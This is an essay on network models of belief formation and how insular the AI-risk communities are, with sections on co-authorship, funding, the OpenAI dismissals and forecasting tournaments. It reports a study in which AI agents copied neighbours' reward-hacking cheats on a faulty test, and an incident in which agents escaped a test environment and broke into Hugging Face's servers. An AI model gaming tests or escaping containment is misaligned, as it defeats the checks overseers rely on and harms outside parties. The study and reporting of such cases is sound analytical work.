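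How carefully people reason about their sources seems to depend on the size of the network and what they know about it. In two experiments, many subjects simply adopted the majority view of their neighbours, especially when they knew little about the network's structure. In an experiment with three-person networks, most behaviour was consistent with fully rational inference. People in a large field who can't see where their colleagues' opinions came from are probably more like the subjects who followed the majority.

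### Guessing in turn

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory of information cascades in the laboratory by having people guess in turn and paying them for correct guesses. Zollman reports that this experiment and several later ones largely confirmed the prediction that groups fail to make full use of their members' evidence. Very long cascades may not behave as the theory predicts.

Individuals follow the theory less closely. Some people give their own evidence too much weight and go against the earlier guesses when they should follow them. Suppose each signal is right 60% of the time, and the first two people have made the same guess. If the third person's signal points the other way, they would be right 60% of the time by following the first two and only 40% by following their own signal. But a person who follows their own signal also reveals it to everyone who guesses later, so the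 mistake can help the group. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) found that people also buy private evidence more often than a perfectly rational person would.

Other mistakes make cascades worse. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) found that people give weight to guesses made late in a cascade, although those guesses carry no new information. They also found that people given strong enough evidence to justify breaking a cascade did not always break it. In *Social Learning through Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Hyndman 2012), people could pay to see earlier decisions. Those who paid were often worse at predicting, partly because they tended to conform. A small charge for looking improved decisions overall, as the theory predicted, presumably because it led some people to rely on their own evidence.

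Hung and Plott (2001) found that people behaved differently when they were paid for a correct majority, or for matching other people's guesses, than when they were paid for being right themselves. Cascade experiments that pay only for correct individual guesses may therefore be a poor guide to a profession that rewards agreement.

### Published claims about drugs and genes

The models are harder to test on real science, because nobody can assign scientists to networks at random and it may take decades to learn which of their beliefs were true. Danchev and colleagues found claims that could be checked independently, in the thousands of papers reporting that a particular drug increases or decreases the activity of a particular gene. They compared 51,292 of these claims with measurements from LINCS L1000, a programme that used robots to measure such effects on a large scale, without selecting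 results to suit any group of researchers. They counted a claim as replicated if the effect went in the same direction.

The published claims matched the robots' results 55.6% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance. This was partly because many effects varied with cell type, dose or duration. To study the role of networks, Danchev and colleagues kept only claims that several papers supported and whose effects held across these conditions. This left 2,493 claims from 1,282 papers.

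Danchev and colleagues measured how unevenly the papers on each claim were distributed among authors. In a centralized community, a few people write most of the papers on a claim. The odds of replication in the most centralized community were 0.36 times those in the least centralized, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.27 to 0.48. A claim with a 75% chance of replicating in the least centralized community would have about a 52% chance in the most centralized. Claims were also more likely to replicate if the papers about them had different authors, used different methods and cited different earlier work. These characteristics tend to occur together. When the researchers put them all into one statistical model, centralization and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of the others.

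Agreement between papers was a poor guide to reliability when the papers shared authors. Two papers agreed 98.9% of the time if they had an author in common and 88.9% of the time if they did not. But a claim with wide support only from a centralized community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. When authors confirm their own result, their papers may be little more evidence than one investigation, just as ten colleagues' opinions are little more evidence than one if nine of them followed the tenth.

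Danchev and colleagues examined 295 well-supported claims and found that the community studying a claim was much more centralized when the first paper to confirm it shared an author with the original paper. They suggest that a close group's early work on a claim may discourage other researchers from studying it or reporting their findings.

However, centralization may not cause the lower replication rate. Some claims may interest few outsiders because they look doubtful, and laboratories that fail to confirm a claim may never publish. Danchev and colleagues adjusted for how much each effect varied between conditions, but that doesn't rule out either possibility. Their data also show who wrote the papers but not who heard about whose results, so the findings are more direct evidence for independent investigation than for limiting communication.

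### Cheating among AI agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems that included a faulty test, which agents could pass only by breaking the rules. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, but in a later one 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Vaid then planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. These results are about behaviour, since an agent may copy a cheat because it works or seems to be allowed, without coming to believe anything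 false. None of the 3,055 agents in these networks that went on to a second problem cheated on it, so they may only have been copying a solution to the first. Some models were also less susceptible than others, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. People form beliefs over years, from many sources whose reputations they know, so these experiments are weak evidence about how human beliefs spread.

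### Predictions that still need a direct test

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Groups with less efficient networks do better on hard search problems | Mixed; it depends on the task and on how people copy |
| Well-connected people pull group estimates towards their own | Confirmed in two experiments |
| A complete network is among the best at combining estimates | Contradicted in one experiment |
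| Groups that guess in turn waste their members' evidence | Largely confirmed, though individuals depart from the theory |
| Findings from overlapping research teams are less reliable | Supported by a correlation in one field |
| Conformity stops groups from testing the better option | Experiments like Asch's confirm the pressure on individuals, not this effect on groups |
| Sparse networks beat dense ones on bandit problems | Little direct evidence from groups of people |
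| Distrust permanently divides people who share honest data | Little direct evidence from groups of people |

Zollman writes that many predictions about groups remain untested. The experiments he cites on bandit problems involve people acting alone, and he warns against applying them uncritically to groups. One reason direct tests are scarce may be that the Zollman effect is small. With ten agents, he found a gap of 89% against 97%. An experimenter would need about 155 groups of each kind, or more than 3,000 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. Each person would also have to run 1,000 trials a round, as Zollman's agents did. Smaller batches would be more practical, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that they can make the effect larger.

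Experiments give some support to the assumptions behind the trust models. Marks and colleagues found that political disagreement reduces trust on unrelated tasks, and Zollman reports that experiments have confirmed aspects of Laputa. But these results don't show that distrust can permanently split a community whose members all see the same honest data. An experimenter could test this by giving groups a bandit problem and telling only half the groups what each of their members currently believes. If O'Connor and Weatherall's mechanism works in people, lasting splits should be more common in the groups that were told.

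## How insular are the communities that form beliefs about AI risk?

Much of the thinking about AI risk comes from three groups. AI safety researchers work at AI companies, non-profit organisations and universities. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and their movement supplied much of the field's early talent and funding. Rationalists gather on the LessWrong forum and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish. Many people belong to more than one group, but Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* points out that AI safety and effective altruism are not the same thing.

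### Who writes papers with whom

The best measurements come from Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study of AI safety and AI ethics. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Their network contains the 4,564 people who wrote at least two of these papers.

In this network, 83.1% of co-author links join authors from the same field. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, the share would be roughly 50%. Of the links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors. The equivalent share for ethics is 68.2%. Both are below 83.1% because links between the fields lower both shares. By this measure, safety researchers are only slightly more insular than ethics researchers.

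However, the percentages don't show the 2,328 people, just over half the network, who count as "mixed" because their papers contain keywords from both fields. One ethics keyword in a safety paper is enough to put someone in this group. The three percentages are consistent with each other only if every counted link joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have either ignored the links of mixed authors or assigned each of these authors to one field.

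They also measured how many steps separate two authors, where each step goes from one co-author to another.

| Pair of authors | Within 3 steps | Within 5 steps | Within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in safety | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both in ethics | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One in each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

If the field labels were random, 21.5% of the safety–ethics pairs would be within five steps, so the gap between the fields is real. But an ethics author is slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of a given ethics author. Safety researchers are unusually well connected to one another, and ethics researchers are more scattered. By seven steps, the difference between same-field and cross-field pairs is no longer statistically significant.

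The whole network of safety and ethics authors depends on a few prolific people, and connections between the two fields depend on them only a little more than connections in general. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that the connection between the fields is fragile, but when they shuffled the field labels at random, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths.

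These figures are an imperfect guide to the people who worry about extinction. The safety keywords include "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "distributional shift", so an author may count as a safety researcher without having any view about AI risk. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where the most closely knit part of the field publishes much of its work, so it could understate that group's insularity.

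Two fields can have separate groups of co-authors and still study some of the same subjects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. The ethics papers came from two conferences. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so the safety papers came from an earlier collection and from the websites of laboratories and researchers. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and harms that have already happened, while safety papers focused on anticipating risks from more capable systems. But both fields were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

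### Shared money and shared forums

Funding and training also connect people in the field, as co-authorship does. Transformer reported in 2025 that Coefficient Giving, a foundation with close links to effective altruism, had given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small circle of like-minded donors also pays for MATS and ARENA, programmes that train new safety researchers. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, so the field is attracting many newcomers, but they often learn the subject from people already in it.

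Staff also move between organisations. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI. METR has since hired people from the leading AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. An AI company, the organisation that tests its models and the foundation that funds safety research may therefore all draw on the same pool of people. These ties don't show that anyone's judgement is biased, and Transformer's sources generally thought people handled them in good faith.

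Funders can influence opinion in a field without trying to. They look for work that makes sense to them, so researchers who share their outlook find it easier to stay in the field. Critics of effective altruism also point out that much of its research appears as blog posts or foundation reports. When someone does commission a review, the reviewers often share the movement's outlook and can't reject the work. Authors then cite one another's posts, which can make a few investigations look like many.

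David Krueger, an AI professor who takes AI risk seriously, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine-learning venues. They told him that the people they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were busy and nobody wanted to do it. A better reason is that publishing there is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a long time in AI.

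Publishing mainly for colleagues has drawbacks. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their answers, reinvent existing methods. The Alignment Forum is harder to publish in than most academic journals in one respect, because applicants must first win the trust of existing members. Its moderators say that a job in AI alignment isn't enough to qualify for membership, and they suggest posting good work on LessWrong.

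Much of the field also avoided the public for years. According to Transformer, safety advocates feared that attention would start a race to build more powerful AI. They had some reason to, because Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. This kind of insularity limits what outsiders hear. It can also limit what members hear, as Nguyen's epistemic bubble does, because outsiders can't object to arguments they haven't seen.

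### Selecting people who agree

Effective altruists often look for colleagues who are "value-aligned", meaning roughly that they share the movement's aims and general outlook. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, has warned that less aligned people could otherwise come to dominate the community. This preference makes teams efficient, because nobody has to keep defending the basics. Critics inside the movement worry that it also makes mistakes harder to notice.

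1. Central organisations hire and fund people who share their outlook.
2. Those people go on to make hiring and funding decisions themselves, often after moving between the same few organisations.
3. Newcomers see which views lead to jobs and grants. People who feel out of place leave or never join.
4. Members who remain find it easy to raise small disagreements but risky to raise fundamental ones. The movement prizes intelligence and regards its leaders as exceptionally intelligent, so someone who questions a leader's decision may seem not to have understood it.

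The fourth step creates pressure to conform even if nobody wants to silence critics. Some members say they have kept objections to themselves for fear of losing respect or funding. It is hard to know how common this is, because the account rests largely on personal experience, much of it from before 2020.

Effective altruism's own surveys show unusual agreement on at least one basic question. In 2019, 81% of respondents leaned towards consequentialism, the view that the results of an action determine whether it is right, compared with 23% of professional philosophers in an earlier survey. A movement devoted to doing the most good will attract consequentialists from the start, so this gap doesn't show that effective altruists talked one another into the view.

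### Disagreement inside the field

People who work in AI safety disagree more than this picture suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them between March 2023 and February 2024 and found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story that an AI system with the wrong goals seizes power, while two explicitly rejected it. Others were more worried about extreme inequality, a collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence.

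McLean also asked what mistakes the AI safety community had made. The answers included many of the criticisms that outsiders make.

| Criticism | Interviewees who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| The leading AI companies, which safety concerns helped to inspire, probably shouldn't exist | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Wrong to call for a pause in AI development | 3 |

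These figures are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. Some criticisms were severe. Alex Turner objected to the "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers and said that a claim in *Superintelligence* about how AI systems learn was entirely mistaken. Ole Jorgensen thought many people defer to others without realising it.

The interviews are better evidence that dissent exists than of how common it is. McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would make the field look more divided than it is. But every participant accepted, at least to some extent, that AI could be an existential risk, so the sample excludes the deepest disagreement. It also includes nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and several interviewees criticised.

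The community's forums publish criticism too. Krueger posted his findings about publishing habits on LessWrong, which also promoted the replication of Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions. The Effective Altruism Forum has published long essays about deference and the influence of funders. But the community does not necessarily act on the criticism it publishes. Two years after McLean's interviewees called the field too insular, Transformer wrote that people in the field were still mostly talking to each other.

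Some insiders think the community checks its ideas well. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* describes how its writer used to wonder whether members had adopted the movement's main ideas because they were accurate or because they were catchy. The writer became much more confident after joining Forethought, a research organisation, and meeting the movement's leaders. *What We Owe the Future*, a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, took more than a decade of full-time work, and many people examined its arguments before publication.

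This is useful evidence of effort, and it comes from someone who has seen the process. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the people doing the checking mostly belong to the same movement. The author also recommends treating a remark by MacAskill or his fellow philosopher Toby Ord as an expert's considered conclusion. That may be sensible advice for one reader, but if thousands of people follow it, their agreement will reflect the judgement of a few.

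### Concern outside the group

Much of the public worries about AI too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another poll that month.

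*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Many people therefore seem to hold this belief without safety researchers' commitment to it.

The polls also can't show where the public's concern came from. The Express Tribune notes that its poll followed warnings from industry figures, and some of those who warn about AI learned the arguments from the communities described here. Other members of the public may have become worried after using AI or reading about accidents. Public concern counts as independent support only to the extent that it didn't come from these communities' arguments.

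### Bubble or echo chamber?

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, whose members don't hear relevant voices, from echo chambers, whose members hear them but have learned to distrust them. The AI risk communities show clear signs of a bubble in relation to some academic fields, including reinvented methods. Gillian Hadfield, who studies how societies make rules, told McLean that many safety researchers misunderstand human values because they don't consult social scientists. These researchers tend to assume a fixed list of values that everyone shares, whereas social scientists see norms as products of how people interact.

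These communities show less sign of insularity around the central arguments about AI risk. Their members know many objections and produce some of the best ones. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* credits Ord with the best arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, although he thinks one is reasonably likely. The community admires him for strengthening the opposing case, which suggests that it doesn't avoid opposing arguments.

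Evidence of an echo chamber is more mixed. Two of McLean's interviewees said safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, on the grounds that extinction matters infinitely more than the harms ethicists study. That judgement about priorities doesn't imply that ethicists are dishonest or incompetent. More worryingly, some members seem to think outsiders are less rational. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, recalled people complaining that stupid or irrational newcomers were flooding into the field. If members attribute disagreement to a lack of intelligence, they can dismiss objections without considering them.

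Secrecy can have a similar effect. Ajeya Cotra told McLean that some researchers, including those at MIRI, had been too secretive about their results. They feared that publishing would help companies build more capable AI or encourage more investment in it. That fear is reasonable if the risk is real, but the secrecy also lets members assume that any unconvinced outsider hasn't seen the best evidence. Cotra thought secrecy was more likely a sign of weak results, since other people have had little chance to correct them.

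The most revealing test of insularity would be how a community treats respected members who stop believing in the risk. Turner could reject well-known arguments and still count as an expert, which suggests that people can question the reasons for the belief without losing their standing. But none of McLean's interviewees had given up the belief itself. Interviews with people who have, and with their former colleagues, would help to show how such people are treated.

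### Communities that dismiss the risk

The same questions apply to people who think AI risk is exaggerated. According to Krueger, most academics dismissed AI alignment as "very fringe" until recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has also written that some established researchers regard LessWrong users as overconfident beginners.

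Some of this distrust was reasonable. LessWrong had hosted confident claims with little evidence, and no profession can examine every unusual theory. But researchers who expect someone to recruit them to a religion are unlikely to look closely at the argument. In that respect they resembled safety researchers who ignored the social sciences. Academics have since become more interested, and Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. That change suggests many academics had not been in an echo chamber.

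Attacks on people's motives come closer to Nguyen's definition. Transformer reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen dismissed efforts to communicate about AI risk as "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money". Someone who accepts this description has a reason to reject the next warning without reading it. But one investor's remark doesn't show what a whole community believes, and effective altruists do fund much of the work he attacked. A fair comparison would need interviews with sceptics, similar to McLean's interviews with safety researchers.

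AI ethics is a different case, because many ethicists object to the emphasis on extinction without denying that it is possible. They most often complain that speculative dangers take money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find discrediting tactics on both sides. Some critics accuse the founders of AI safety of bad intentions, and some safety researchers dismiss ethics as non-technical and irrelevant to humanity's future. Such exchanges can drive away newcomers and people with mixed or uncertain views, who might otherwise have connected the two fields.

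### Pressure inside companies

Many safety researchers work for the companies whose products they study, and those companies can restrict what the researchers tell outsiders. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an elaborate review process in which policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering. Researchers sometimes avoided a project because they didn't expect to be able to publish it. Another former OpenAI researcher said claims about AI's benefits were much easier to get approved than claims about its drawbacks. This pressure works against belief in AI risk, whereas pressure to conform within the safety community would tend to support it.

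A dispute in October 2026 raised the question of whether employees could speak freely to outside experts. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

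Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, gave their version a week later. They said they had acted within their jobs and within OpenAI's norms at the time, and denied leaking information to the press about a less easily monitored type of model. Each of them described a different background to the dismissals:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
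- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he believed senior people at OpenAI supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

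OpenAI disputes their account. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

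The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But a dismissal can discourage others whatever the reason for it, because colleagues have to guess which behaviour to avoid. Korbak and colleagues feared this was already happening at OpenAI. They wrote that if conduct that was normal a month earlier could now end a career, everyone there would have to guess what was still allowed. OpenAI's refusal to give details may protect the people involved, but it also makes guessing harder.

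So far, the evidence that the dismissals discouraged anyone comes mainly from the dismissed employees, who wrote within days of losing their jobs. Their letter is also evidence that OpenAI had been fairly open before. In it, they describe a culture in which staff could disagree openly and consult outside organisations, and they say that 394 employees signed a petition about slowing the development of the most advanced AI. A better test of the dismissals' effect would be whether employees keep signing such petitions and speaking to evaluators like METR.

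The dispute also shows that a group can be insular at more than one level. METR is outside OpenAI but belongs to the same AI safety community as many of OpenAI's safety staff. If employees stopped talking to METR, OpenAI would become more isolated from that community. Continuing to talk to METR would keep OpenAI open to outside evaluators, but it would not make the wider community any less closed.

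## Do these models apply to a risk that cannot be tested?

A farmer who tries a new crop, the usual example behind Bala and Goyal's bandit model, finds out within a season whether it grew, and can plant something else the next year. The model depends on three features of that situation:

- People can try the uncertain option many times. A single result would be weak evidence about its success rate.
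- Results arrive soon enough to affect the next choice.
- People survive a bad result. A failure costs an agent one payoff, and then the agent revises its credence and chooses again.

Human extinction meets none of these conditions. It can happen only once, most of the argument is about events years or decades away, and nobody would be left to revise a credence. A permanent loss of human control might leave people alive, but they could no longer change course.

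Years without a catastrophe are a poor substitute for trials. Suppose one theory puts the chance of extinction over the next century at 20%, spread evenly across the years, and a rival theory puts it at 0.1%. Someone who starts out thinking the theories equally likely should still give the first a 49% probability after ten uneventful years, and 44% after a hundred. If the danger begins only when AI becomes much more capable, the years before then are even less informative.

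### Which errors correct themselves

In the basic bandit model, only trials of option B provide evidence about B. If B's success rate is either 0.6 or 0.4, as before, each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. An agent who starts with a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, will give up on B once it has seen six more failures than successes, because its odds will then be 9 / 1.5⁶, or about 0.79.

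If B is worse, failures outnumber successes by an average of 0.2 per trial, so the agent gives up on B after about 6 / 0.2 = 30 trials. An agent with a credence of 0.9999 would need about 115 trials. Confidence delays the correction but can't prevent it, because a confident agent keeps testing B.

Even if B is better, the chance that the agent will at some point see six more failures than successes is (0.4 / 0.6)⁶, or about 9%. The agent then switches to A for good.

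| | B is better | B is worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone favours B** | Testing continues and usually confirms the belief | Testing continues until failures correct the error |
| **Everyone favours A** | Nobody tests B, so the error is permanent | Nobody tests B, and the group is right |

A false belief in B therefore corrects itself, but a false preference for A never does. The implication for AI risk depends on what B stands for and what happens when B fails.

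### Two ways to apply the model to AI

Suppose B is building advanced AI and A is holding back. People know roughly what life is like without advanced AI, but they can learn what life is like with it only by building it. A society that wrongly decides building is too dangerous never sees the evidence that would have reassured it, while one that wrongly decides building is safe stops when things go wrong. Excessive worry is then the error that lasts, so a sceptic about AI risk can cite the model in support.

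People are caught in this trap only if almost everyone holds back, since others can learn from the results of even one developer who carries on. Companies are building more capable systems despite the warnings, so worried people are currently getting evidence. The sceptic's argument is therefore a stronger objection to a lasting worldwide ban than to being worried.

Now suppose that if AI is dangerous, each attempt to build a more advanced system has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that if it is safe, the chance is zero. Each time people survive an attempt, they should multiply the odds that AI is dangerous by 0.9. Someone who started with a 50% probability that AI is dangerous will be down to 26% after ten attempts.

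That reasoning is correct, but people in a dangerous world would see the same run of successes until an attempt killed them. They would have only a 35% chance of surviving ten attempts, and they would be most confident just before the disaster. Excessive confidence is now the error that nobody can correct. People who hold back needlessly don't learn that they were wrong either, but they are still alive to reconsider. People who worry about the risk can therefore cite the model too.

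The two versions differ over whether people would survive the first serious failure. Let *q* be the probability that they would if AI is dangerous, and suppose that one such failure would persuade everyone to stop building it. A society that keeps building AI until a serious failure occurs then has probability *q* of surviving and stopping, and probability 1 − *q* of being destroyed. The sceptic's version assumes that *q* is close to 1, and the worrier's assumes that it is close to 0. The standard bandit model assumes that agents survive every failure, which is reasonable when they are choosing between crops.

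The size of the possible gains and losses matters as well. Let *p* be the credence that AI is dangerous, *V* the benefit of building it if it is safe, and *L* the loss if everyone dies. Ignoring the cost of failures that people survive, building is better on average than holding back for ever only if

p(1 − q)L < (1 − p)V

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.9, building is worthwhile unless the loss is at least 90 times the benefit. With *q* = 0.1, that threshold falls to 10 times. Sceptics and worriers disagree about these quantities, and the model can't supply them, so each side has to put in its own view of the danger to get an answer.

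People can gather some evidence about *q*. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, and people survived the failure and investigated it. Some failures therefore serve as warnings, but this doesn't show that a warning would come before the worst failure.

### Opinions about the final outcome

Zollman distinguishes models in which people must search for information, models in which they receive it without searching, and models in which they only combine what they already have. The last kind best fits the question of whether AI will cause extinction, because people form a first opinion from arguments and analogies and then mostly hear what others think. As in information cascades and linear pooling, agreement can grow much faster than the evidence behind it.

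Even these models fit AI risk imperfectly. Golub and Jackson's result about large groups assumes that people's initial opinions are correct on average. Nobody can check this assumption for opinions about extinction, because there are no past cases to compare them with. The models can explain how a community might waste its evidence or count it twice, but they can't be used to judge how good that evidence was.

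A single probability can also hide what kind of opinion it expresses. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Someone asked how confident to be that a star will come up might reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asked whether a star could come up might answer 4/6. Averaging their answers would give 5/12, although the two people never disagreed about the die. Some differences between people's estimates of extinction risk may also arise because they are answering different questions, and averaging would not resolve them.

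### Claims that people can check

The case for worrying about AI also rests on narrower claims, and people can check many of these.

| Claim | How people can check it | Models that fit best |
|---|---|---|
| AI will cause human extinction | Nobody could check it in time to learn from the result | Cascades and linear pooling |
| Current AI systems deceive people or evade control in safety tests | By running experiments, which others can repeat | Bandit models |
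| AI is speeding up AI research | By measuring progress, often with data that only companies have | Trust models |
| AI will reach a certain test score by a certain date | By waiting | Trust models |

Safety tests resemble a bandit problem because somebody has to decide to run them, and people who suspect a danger have the most reason to. If they are wrong, their experiments should keep failing to find it, whereas if everyone wrongly dismisses the danger, nobody looks for it. For this kind of claim, mistaken worry is therefore more likely to be corrected than mistaken dismissal, but only if the experiments can give a negative result. If researchers count almost any odd behaviour as scheming, they will seem to find scheming whether or not it is there. This is one reason to want the better methods that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Some experiments do give reassuring results. In Vaid's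 networks of AI agents, for example, cheating did not carry over to a second problem.

Test scores for new AI models appear regardless of what anyone believes about AI risk, so they will keep appearing even if a community loses interest. The remaining danger is that people will reject results from sources they distrust.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Many arguments about AI risk include the claim that AI will help build better AI, which will help build still better AI. By late 2026, researchers could measure the beginning of this process. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data from the AI company Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of its employees.

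METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found Anthropic had made about as much progress on standard tests in one year as in the previous two. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

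The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica notes that estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Progress may also be slower on tasks that are hard to define or grade.

Outsiders can't repeat the measurement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. Readers so have to decide how far to trust METR. If they judge a source by whether it shares their beliefs, as O'Connor and Weatherall's agents do, a sceptic may discount the report because METR belongs to the AI safety community, while someone already worried about AI may accept it too easily.

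There are better reasons to trust METR than agreement. It takes no payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models, and it has published a partly reassuring conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

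The main result also surprised some of the people who were already worried. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Groupthink is a less likely explanation for a result that the group didn't expect. But this surprise gave them more reason to worry, so it doesn't show how readily they would accept a reassuring result.

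Faster research is only one step in an argument for catastrophe, and even this step may become harder to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### When sceptics and worriers worked together

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the risk from various threats to humanity. They included experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's estimates much in four months of discussion,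 despite incentives to share their best arguments.

Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other enough, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what they disagree about and what evidence would change their minds.

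The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all from the earlier tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and others in effective altruism recommended the 11 "concerned" participants, who included AI safety researchers. Open Philanthropy also paid for the study. The concerned participants' opinions may therefore have been far from independent. The institute chose both groups because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between them can't show how common either view is.

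Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and in video calls, where each had to summarise the other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse of the population or the world economy lasting at least a million years. A permanent loss of human control did not count unless it led to one of these.

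| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

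Severe harm here means extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

Forecasts on the main question changed only slightly, and little of that change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4.

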